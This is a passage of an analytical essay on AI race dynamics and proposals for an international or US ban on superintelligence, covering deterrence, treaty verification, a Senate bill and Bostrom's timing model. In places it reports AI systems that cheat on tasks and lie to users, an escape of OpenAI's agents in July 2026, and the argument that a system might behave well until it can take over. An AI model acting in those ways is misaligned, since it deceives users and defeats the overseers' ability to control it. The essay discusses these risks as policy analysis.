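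He also wanted a long lead for safety. A country two years ahead could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure it could control its systems, but a country two months ahead couldn't. He called a safety treaty "fanciful", at least until somebody had clearly won, because he thought a country that secretly built the first superintelligence would gain everything, whereas one that secretly adds a few nuclear warheads gains little when both sides already have thousands. So he wanted the United States to get far enough ahead that China knew it would lose, and then to offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules.

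In *The Project*, another essay in the series, Aschenbrenner argued that a company couldn't do this. He said companies couldn't keep out Chinese spies, and no chief executive should command the equivalent of a nuclear arsenal. The special governance structures of AI companies had "collapsed the first time they were tested", he wrote, while courts, constitutions and officers who refuse illegal orders had lasted for centuries. He predicted that the US government would take charge by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through contracts like those it has with Boeing. As of December 2026, competing private companies still make the leading American models.

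### Amodei's coalition and the Action Plan

In October 2024 Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies should lead in AI. The coalition would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share the benefits with more and more countries in exchange for their support. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* argues that his plan and Aschenbrenner's both rest on the claim that AI could give one superpower a decisive strategic advantage.

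Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in January in *The Adolescence of Technology*, giving more attention than before to what democracies might do with such power. His rule, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, was that they should use AI for defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He worried most about four tools: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and AI strategic advisers. He found the weapons and the advisers harder to rule out, because a democracy might need them to defend itself, but feared they would leave too few "fingers on the button". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements, and the aim of democratic leadership had not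 changed.

A company that helps a democracy get ahead can't make it accept limits afterwards. In February 2026, the US government objected to Amodei's rule in a dispute between Anthropic and the US military over two of the four tools, autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans.

Meanwhile, the US government had begun to describe AI development as a race. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Trump administration called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. The plan's main aims were to remove regulations, speed up permits for data centres and power plants, sell American AI to allies and enforce the limits on selling advanced chips to rivals. It also called for research on how to understand and control AI models, but it set no conditions under which American developers should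 slow down.

The plan presents winning mostly as having the largest AI industry and setting the world's standards, which is a different contest from the one Aschenbrenner describes. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reserves the word "race" for a contest with a finish line, such as a decisive strategic advantage, and remarks that there is no race for GDP. The argument for accepting a high risk of disaster applies only if the country that comes second can't try again, and in a contest for market share it can.

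### How a race could defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence but argue that they are reasons not to race. The assumptions are that the first superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack the data centres before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of avoiding nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid an attack. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no rival to race against. The United States might try to hide the project, but it would be too big. Or China might hold back because it expected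 to win, but then the race would be close and the Americans would have no lead to give them time for safety work. Better security could stop China from keeping up by stealing the results, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

If the project survives, superintelligence gives it a decisive advantage only when the system's abilities grow very suddenly, since otherwise other countries would catch up or intervene. But sudden growth also gives researchers the least time to work out how to control the system, and losing control is most dangerous when the system can defeat any army.

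Even if the researchers keep control, whoever commands a system that can defeat China's armed forces can also defeat everybody else in the United States. Aschenbrenner counted on officers to refuse illegal orders, but a government with AI soldiers wouldn't need those officers. A secret, hurried project to protect democracy could leave democracy dependent on the goodwill of the few people in charge.

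Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would rather hold back together than race. This is a *trust dilemma*, like the second version of Grace's game, in which each side should do whatever it expects the other to do. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so inspections could be far from perfect. But this threshold depends on the low payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, a country should hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same.

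The best reply is that a country can't choose for its rival, and Katzke and Futerman give an example that supports this. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. The risk is then 10% if it builds and 20% if it waits, so a government that cares only about survival builds. A mutual halt would be better for both countries, but that doesn't change the calculation unless a halt is available.

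But in the same example, waiting would be the safer choice if an agreement brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%, even if some risk of cheating remained. Waiting would also be safer if the danger of war or dictatorship added more than ten percentage points to the risk of building. The case for a national race therefore depends on a rival that is likely to build anyway and that an agreement could do little to restrain.

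The danger of war may be smaller than Katzke and Futerman suggest. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also oppose racing, but they find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power to stop work that looks harmless. They think the risk would rise if one side could see that the other's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. The Soviet Union responded to the American nuclear monopoly after 1945 with spying and its own bomb project rather than an attack.

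Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about inspections. They think a superintelligence project would stand out from civilian AI because it would need the largest data centres. But companies now use such data centres to build and run commercial products, so an inspector who found one would still have to work out what it was being used for. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control doesn't suit AGI and suggests other arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military uses from civilian ones.

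### Three arguments against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the same assumptions but add dangers that technical safety research can't remove. They list five ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe: AI systems that seize power, people who misuse systems that work as intended, a war to stop a rival, a series of shocks that causes society to break down, and a gradual transfer of control to machines. Alignment by itself deals only with the first, so a country that won the race and aligned its AI perfectly could still suffer one of the others.

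Their second argument is that the protections against these dangers are largely social and can't be hurried the way research can. Parliaments have to debate laws, rival governments have to negotiate, and institutions have to adapt. A race leaves less time for this and encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder.

The third argument is that a race makes safety research less effective. Much of this research consists of tests that show whether a model is dangerous, and these are useful only if somebody can stop when a model fails. A race makes stopping harder. It also speeds up development, and if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each model, or to use it for safety work, before a stronger one replaces it.

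Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their case by changing the payoffs in a simple game between two countries. The numbers below are one country's payoffs, and only their order is meant to matter.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
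| After doubting that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The three arguments change only one number, and they leave racing as the better choice whatever the rival does. Even in the third row, a country never does worse by racing than by holding back. The last row, which assumes that cooperation works and brings large benefits, is the only one where holding back is the best response to a rival that also holds back. Lowering the value of racing alone as well could have made the case stronger, since a country can lose control of its AI even without a rival.

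They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because a country that races convinces its rival that it has to race too. *Against Aschenbrenner* makes the same objection to *Situational Awareness*, arguing that describing AI as a struggle for national survival makes that struggle more likely.

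### Threatening sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a third option in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that tried to build a superintelligence and dominate the others could expect them to attack its project, first with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. If every government expected this, none would try. The three also wanted countries to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to use AI to strengthen their own economies.

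Yudkowsky had wanted countries to be willing to bomb data centres to enforce a treaty. This plan relies on rivals' fear of one another instead of a treaty. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives two reasons China might be afraid. A small American lead could grow very quickly once AI did the research, and the United States could use that lead to hold back China's own AI. If the Americans lost control of a superintelligence, it could overpower China as well.

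The main weakness is that a government wouldn't know when to attack. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but a data centre training a dangerous system may look just like one training a better chatbot. A rival may not believe a threat of war made early, while the work still seems harmless, but it may already have finished by the time the evidence is clear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a government that wrongly decides a particular data centre holds its rival's most advanced project and fires missiles at it. They add that AI may make computer networks so secure that sabotage stops working, which would leave missiles as the only threat.

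Deterrence also wouldn't stop chips and training methods from improving, so a project would need less and less equipment and become harder to find. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think deterrence might allow more time for safety research and negotiation. They can't say whether deterrence or a race would be more likely to end in nuclear war.

### What earlier racers believed about their rivals

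Both sides of this argument refer to the atomic bomb. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build one. Aschenbrenner describes how slowly officials reacted. Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, and a full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner takes this as evidence that governments recognize a threat late and then act on an enormous scale.

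But Germany was hardly racing. In early 1942 its army decided that a bomb wouldn't come in time to affect the war and gave up control of the research, and German scientists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. In November 1944 the Allies captured papers in Strasbourg and learned from them how far behind Germany was. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards because its original purpose had gone, but almost everyone else stayed.

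The physicists had good reason to be afraid in 1939. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission the year before, and a Nazi bomb would have been a catastrophe. If the physicists made a mistake, it was to carry on for nearly three years after Germany had effectively dropped out, as though the race were still close.

The United States had greatly underestimated its lead over Germany, but it overestimated its lead over the Soviet Union. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It was close to a copy of the American plutonium bomb, which Klaus Fuchs and other spies had described in detail while the two countries were allies.

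The United States also overestimated its rival in the missile race of the 1950s. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a supposed *missile gap* with the Soviet Union. Satellite photographs showed the next year that there was no such gap, but the United States still went on to deploy about a thousand Minuteman missiles. Soviet leaders realized that the Americans now knew how weak the Soviet Union was, and in 1962 they secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba. The belief in a gap had helped to bring about an arms race, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States.

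Rendall and colleagues see a similar danger with China. They argue that China doesn't appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They point out that AI work lacks the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from technology companies with an interest in avoiding regulation. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

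This is good evidence that China had not openly begun a crash programme, but weaker evidence about what it is doing in secret or will do next. Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence, and the Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long a government can hide a large project. But participants in both the atomic and missile races treated what a rival might be able to do as evidence of what it was doing. This time, American governments could check more carefully what a rival is doing before they accept extra risk to win.

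### How large the lead is

The United States has a very large lead in computing power and a small one in published models. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In 2024 Aschenbrenner had expected China to outbuild the United States because he thought electricity, more than chips, would limit the largest data centres. Epoch AI found that China has plenty of energy, but that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, the leading American designer.

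Models are much closer. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Kimi, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, is the best *open-weight* model, meaning one that anybody can download. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

Neither number directly measures the gap between the two countries. Raschka's comes from general benchmarks, and the gap can vary by skill. In October, Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the gap between the countries' best systems could be longer than three months. It could also be shorter if a Chinese company is holding back a model better than Kimi.

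Several companies also share the American lead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete closely, so one that stopped for three months would probably fall behind its American rivals before a Chinese company caught up. Aschenbrenner recognised this when he wrote that Western laboratories would have to coordinate to use some of their lead to work on safety.

### Chips, copying and theft

The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Amodei supports these export controls because they would give democracies a few extra years to build AI more carefully. The controls appeal to people who want both to win and to be careful, since they slow the rival without speeding up the leader. But the government has applied them unevenly. For example, it has agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as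 a sign that the United States hasn't consistently behaved like a country in a race. The controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. In December 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek said that Huawei chips were already handling substantial traffic for one of its models.

Export controls also can't stop *distillation*, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to a great many questions. The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026) that three American security agencies had accused Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and three other companies of doing this on an "industrial scale". Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though it can breach the terms on which companies sell access. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), quoted an American official who called it the main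 reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one of several reasons.

Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so a company can protect its lead by not releasing its best one. Theft of the model itself would remove that lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five levels of security, with a company at the fifth able to withstand the most determined efforts of a powerful state. They put AI companies at the second or third level in 2025 and thought they could not reach the fifth quickly. After a theft, the rival would still need enough chips and skilled staff to run and improve the model, so the American advantage in computing power would still matter to some extent.

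### What a lead can pay for

A developer that is three months ahead can spend two of them on extra safety tests and still finish first. But it will have only one month of its lead left when its next, more dangerous model is ready, unless it has moved faster than its rival in the meantime. More computing power can help it rebuild the lead, but only by speeding up again. The six-month delay that Aschenbrenner imagined is twice as long as the lead that Raschka measured.

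A country that delays might lose less of its lead than this if its rival depends on copying, as the follower does in Gan's scenario. Theft has the opposite effect, and the leader may not know it has happened. A country that believes it is a year ahead might stop for six months of safety work while its rival runs a stolen copy of the same system. Constant fear of such theft may keep the leader from ever stopping.

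A long lead also doesn't make a government careful. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed the United States would want to use its lead for safety, but the Trump administration has sought "global AI dominance" and shown little concern about alignment. In September 2026 Trump wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a government that believes this has no obvious reason to give up any of its lead for safety.

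## Proposals to ban superintelligence, 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that no winner of a national race could control what it builds. Arguments for winning such a race assume that the winner could. Yudkowsky had not always expected a public campaign to help. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) recalls that Yudkowsky announced in a post on 1 April 2022, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity".

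The book was deliberately blunt, because MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious messages and might act on a more direct one. Alexander's *Book Review* explains that people who favour small steps think moderate language keeps governments, companies and universities willing to listen.

### The argument of the book

The argument has five premises:

1. Developers can reach superintelligence with methods like today's.
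2. Nobody can choose the goals of a system made this way. Training selects for good performance, and many different goals would lead to it.
3. Few of those goals would give a superintelligence a reason to keep people alive. People use land, energy and materials, and they might switch it off or build a rival.
4. People couldn't stop a superintelligence once it acted against them.
5. They would have only one attempt. Methods tested on weaker systems would have to work the first time on a system able to kill everyone.

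The conclusion is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and knowledge, everyone will die, whatever the builder intended.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the second premise with an analogy to evolution. Humans evolved a taste for sweetness because sugar gave their ancestors energy, but they later invented sweeteners that provide almost no energy. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise come to want something that just happened to accompany helpfulness during training.

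The fifth premise explains why they want a halt rather than just more research. Adler, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that they think engineers might learn to align a superintelligence with enough attempts.

### Why it would not matter who is first

If the argument is right, a careful company barely reduces the risk by winning the race, because it uses much the same methods as a careless one. A careful newcomer that wins reduces the risk only by the difference between the danger of its own system and the danger of anyone else's. If both are close to 100%, the difference is close to zero, and the newcomer only speeds up the race.

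Countries are in the same position. In Tan's model, if the chance of a safe system is zero, neither country wants to go first, even if it expects the other to. If two governments fully believed the book, they could stop without trusting each other, and would mainly need to stop everyone else.

But this holds only if they are nearly certain. With Tan's prize of 100 and building cost of 5, going first is worthwhile once the chance of safety passes 5%. Mowshowitz agrees with most of the book but, in his *Book Review*, adds "probably" before "dies". A government that put the danger at 90% would still do slightly better by going first if a rival was going to build anyway, although it would do far better if both stopped.

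### Objections and replies

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that the book offers a chain of thought experiments instead of evidence and defines intelligence in a way that assumes its conclusion. This is a fair challenge to the third premise, since a system might be very good at solving problems without having lasting goals. However, developers now train agents to pursue goals through long tasks, because customers will pay for such agents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft by four MIRI researchers, also cites models that cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. These cases show that developers have imperfect control over what models learn, but not that the remaining errors would be fatal in a stronger system.

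Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, disputed that there is only one attempt. She argued that if AI improves gradually, researchers can learn from systems almost as capable as the dangerous ones, and she thought the book gave too little reason to expect a sudden jump. Max Harms of MIRI replied that the argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump. Even if progress is gradual, he argued, developers at some point move from systems that couldn't take over to one that could, and a system that understands this has a reason to behave well until it can take over.

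The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 partly supports both sides. People survived it and could study it, as Collier's view would predict. But OpenAI neither intended nor prevented the agents' behaviour, and a system better at hiding its plans might have given no warning. Gradual progress makes such warnings more likely, but they help only if developers have time to act on them.

AI companies also hope that AI systems will do much of the alignment research themselves. The MIRI researchers answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while systems strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous. Those stronger systems would also have to be aligned or firmly controlled before anyone could rely on their work. These objections are a good reason not to rely entirely on the plan, but they don't rule out a useful stage in between, when AI can speed up safety research but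 can't yet overpower its developers.

Even if the whole argument is sound, it doesn't establish what governments should do. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which maps the claims in the book's argument, finds that the policy depends on two more claims, that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that countries must adopt it now. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for these two far less fully than for the rest.

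### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, released a one-sentence call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, gives two conditions for lifting the ban. Scientists must broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and there must be "strong public buy-in".

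The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Meghan, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatures, including five from Nobel laureates.

A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that the proposed ban was not another temporary pause. The statement sets no date for lifting the ban and doesn't name anyone to judge whether scientists agree or the public has consented. People who expect a solution in five years and people who never expect one can both sign it. That helped make the coalition broad, but its members could disagree sharply once a company announced that its system was safe.

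### How a halt would work

A treaty has to specify details that a one-sentence statement can leave out. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already included a draft moratorium, modelled partly on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The MIRI researchers' 2025 draft is much more detailed. The treaty would begin with a council of the United States and China, which could add other members.

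The main limit would apply to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers could use up to 10²² operations without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ they would need approval and monitoring, and above 10²⁴ training would be illegal. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so training another model on that scale would be illegal. People could keep using existing models.

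To enforce this, member countries would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and gather both in monitored data centres. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s anywhere else. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does 10¹⁵ operations a second and half of those are useful, they would need about four years to reach the upper limit. A cheater would therefore have to hide many more chips or find a better training method.

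The draft also restricts research, because better methods let developers reach the same level of ability with fewer operations. The researchers cite an estimate that the number needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, a developer five years from now could do with 10²⁴ operations what takes about 240 times as many today. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and eventually ordinary home computers might be enough. The draft would ban work on more capable general AI, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. The researchers admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

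Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. If one still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then use other means to disrupt the project. A treaty article quoted in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* similarly requires members to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" against such work in non-member states. These measures could threaten a small country that has one large data centre, but using them against the United States or China could start a nuclear war. The halt therefore can't work unless both countries want it.

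Under the draft, countries might eventually lift the restrictions and let a globally monitored project build superintelligence. Alignment researchers would first have to solve problems successfully for years, experts would have to agree that their methods worked, and controls on misuse would have to be in place. The draft concedes that governments could abuse the power to track chips and scientists, but argues that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence.

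### What inspectors could check

The MIRI researchers think their agreement would have been technically sufficient if countries had adopted it in 2025. Some of the checks were much closer to ready than others:

| Object of the check | Methods available now | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | Governments can count them at the few companies that make them. | Cooperation from every country with an advanced chip factory |
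| Large data centres | Agencies can look for their electricity use and send inspectors. | A sure way to find sites that a government hides |
| Chips already sold | Agencies can combine sales records, compulsory reports and searches. | A complete count that rivals would believe |
| Use of known chips | Inspectors can work on site with physical access. | Tamper-resistant devices that would reduce the need for visits |
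| Banned research | Officials can interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. | A dependable way to detect work that needs few chips |
| Home computers | None | Possibly any method at all |

Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to do the banned research. But an interview can't prove that somebody has stopped thinking about a problem, so the research ban depends more on deterrence and informers than on inspection.

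The draft also lets most chips keep running, which shortens the time a cheating country would need to build superintelligence. The researchers considered dismantling the chips and factories, which might take a decade or more to rebuild, but they doubted that countries would accept the loss. Under Gan's assumptions, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. If both sides did verified safety research, cooperation would be more valuable and the workable pause would lengthen from 18.9 months to 25.5. The MIRI researchers want to be ready for a halt lasting decades.

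They wanted to stop before AI could automate much of AI research. After that point, they wrote, governments would have to control *inference*, the running of finished models, as well as training, which would require more invasive measures. If Amodei is right that recursive self-improvement has begun, the world had already reached that point by December 2026. Governments also can't recall every copy of an open-weight model, so a new version of the draft would have to cover far more than large training runs.

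### The Sanders and Casar bill

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office. OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026) reports a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison. Sanders cited the escape of OpenAI's agents, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

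Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence more broadly than most writers do. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill separately prohibits systems with listed "precursor" traits, which would let the government act before a system was fully superintelligent.

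Reason objected to this breadth in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). The criticism seems right about the wording of the general definition. Today's best models match skilled people at programming, translation and much of mathematics, which is arguably a broad range of tasks. A court might read the definition more narrowly, but developers facing 20 years in prison would want to know in advance whether it covers their models.

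Supporters of a halt can reply that a ban would come too late if it applied only once a system was indisputably superintelligent. The MIRI draft sets its training limit below the level of existing models for much the same reason. But the draft lets people keep using those models, whereas the bill also bans deployment, so with a loose definition it could ban products that millions of people use.

In November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban targets the process that might turn a small lead into lasting control, and it could leave existing products alone. Recursive self-improvement would still be hard to define, because AI already writes most of the leading companies' code. A law might allow an AI to write a program that a human researcher asked for, yet forbid it to choose and run the experiments that produce its successor.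 Inspectors would have to see how each company uses its unreleased models, because they couldn't check compliance by counting chips.

Either ban would initially bind only the United States. The MIRI researchers estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, without enforcement elsewhere, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. The bill had not become law by early December, when Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again urged a ban.

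### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

Any halt also delays the good that a safe superintelligence could do. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asks how long people alive now should be willing to wait for a safer launch. If the launch happens after *t* years, their remaining life expectancy in his model is

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

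The first part counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies their chance of surviving until then by the chance that the launch doesn't kill everyone and by the years they would gain. Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40, and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. The risk of an immediate launch is *p*, and safety research reduces it at rate *r*. The best time to launch is

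*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or immediately, if this gives zero or less.

In one of Bostrom's cases, the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% of its current value each year, which makes *r* about 0.105. Life expectancy is then highest with a wait of 9.4 years, at about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. By the end of that wait, the risk has fallen to about 19%, but roughly 21% of the people have died of other causes. Waiting longer would lower life expectancy, because the additional deaths from other causes would outweigh the further reduction in AI risk.

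The best length of delay depends heavily on the death rate. A constant rate of 1/40 gives the right average life expectancy, but it means 2.5% of people die each year. The real figure is 170,000 deaths a day, or about 0.8% of people a year. Using that rate in the same formula roughly doubles the best delay, to about 20 years, or somewhat less because the people now alive are getting older. Even someone who cares only about existing people could therefore accept a longer delay than Bostrom's table suggests.

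Bostrom's advice on when to pause comes from a more elaborate version of his model, in which safety research goes fastest just after AGI becomes available. In one scenario, where AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 50%, the best choice is to wait 1.3 years after AGI arrives before deploying it. If people could also bring AGI forward, the best choice would be to build it at once and still pause for 1.3 years, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Deployment would then carry a risk of about 26%, compared with 20% on the slower schedule.

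Bostrom prefers that a leading developer use its lead to pause, because such a pause ends when a rival catches up. He thinks a government moratorium is more likely to last too long or to push the work into the military, and that a worldwide ban could become permanent or require oppressive enforcement. He also warns that a pause that comes too early and seems pointless could make people unwilling to pause later. But he concedes that competition leaves little room for the pause he prefers, since the leading developers are only months apart.

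### Replies to Bostrom

The MIRI researchers had already argued against postponing a pause. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a developer that plans to stop at the last safe moment may miss it. Bostrom's schedule also requires people to hold back a finished system when the pressure to use it is greatest.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives a reason to do more of the safety work early, because what researchers learn then can protect every later model, while a late pause leaves earlier stages unprotected. In one of its scenarios, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops AI along the normal path. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Those figures assume that early knowledge still applies to much stronger systems. If researchers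 can't learn anything important without the finished system, Bostrom's order is better.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's model leaves out future generations and people's wishes about anything beyond the length and quality of their own lives, apart from some concern for others now alive. He says most people would refuse a chance to live to 1,000 if it carried even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

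In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one critic argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments usually give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and not much to people in other countries today. That may be true of governments, but it doesn't justify ignoring those people.

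Counting future generations does not automatically favour delay either. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* questions the usual argument that the loss of all future generations outweighs any harm to people alive now. If AIs replaced humanity and had valuable lives, a strict utilitarian would have to count those lives too. People who want humanity itself to survive need a further moral premise, though most of them would readily accept it.

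### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls give some evidence about consent, at least in the United States. The discussion under plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a survey from the time of the statement, in which 64% of respondents said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Later polls were mostly about the speed of AI development. They include Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a YouGov survey for *The Economist* (2026) and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026). Fox News instead asked voters to choose between caution and staying ahead of other countries.

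| Poll | Respondents | Subject or choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 63%, right pace 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | US adults | The same three options | Too quickly: 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans, 59% of independents |
| Fox News | US voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | Careful 8 in 10, rapid 2 in 10 |
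| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | The speed of AI development | Most said too fast |

These answers agree closely across parties and pollsters, and they suggest that the statement's condition of strong public buy-in isn't met in the United States. They are weaker evidence of support for a ban, since someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly may be worried about jobs or privacy and still want the next model. The question about proof of safety leaves out medical treatments that a delay might postpone, and the Fox question doesn't cover what voters would want if China refused to slow down.

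Voters also disagreed about who should oversee AI. In the Fox poll, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. Only 11% chose the president, who would have to negotiate any treaty.

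## Promises and attempts by single companies to hold back, 2023 to 2026

A company can hold back as soon as its managers decide to, while governments need years to agree on a treaty or pass a ban. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to hold back under certain conditions. It withdrew most of that promise in February 2026, but nine months later it delayed its next large training run anyway.

### The conditional pause of 2023

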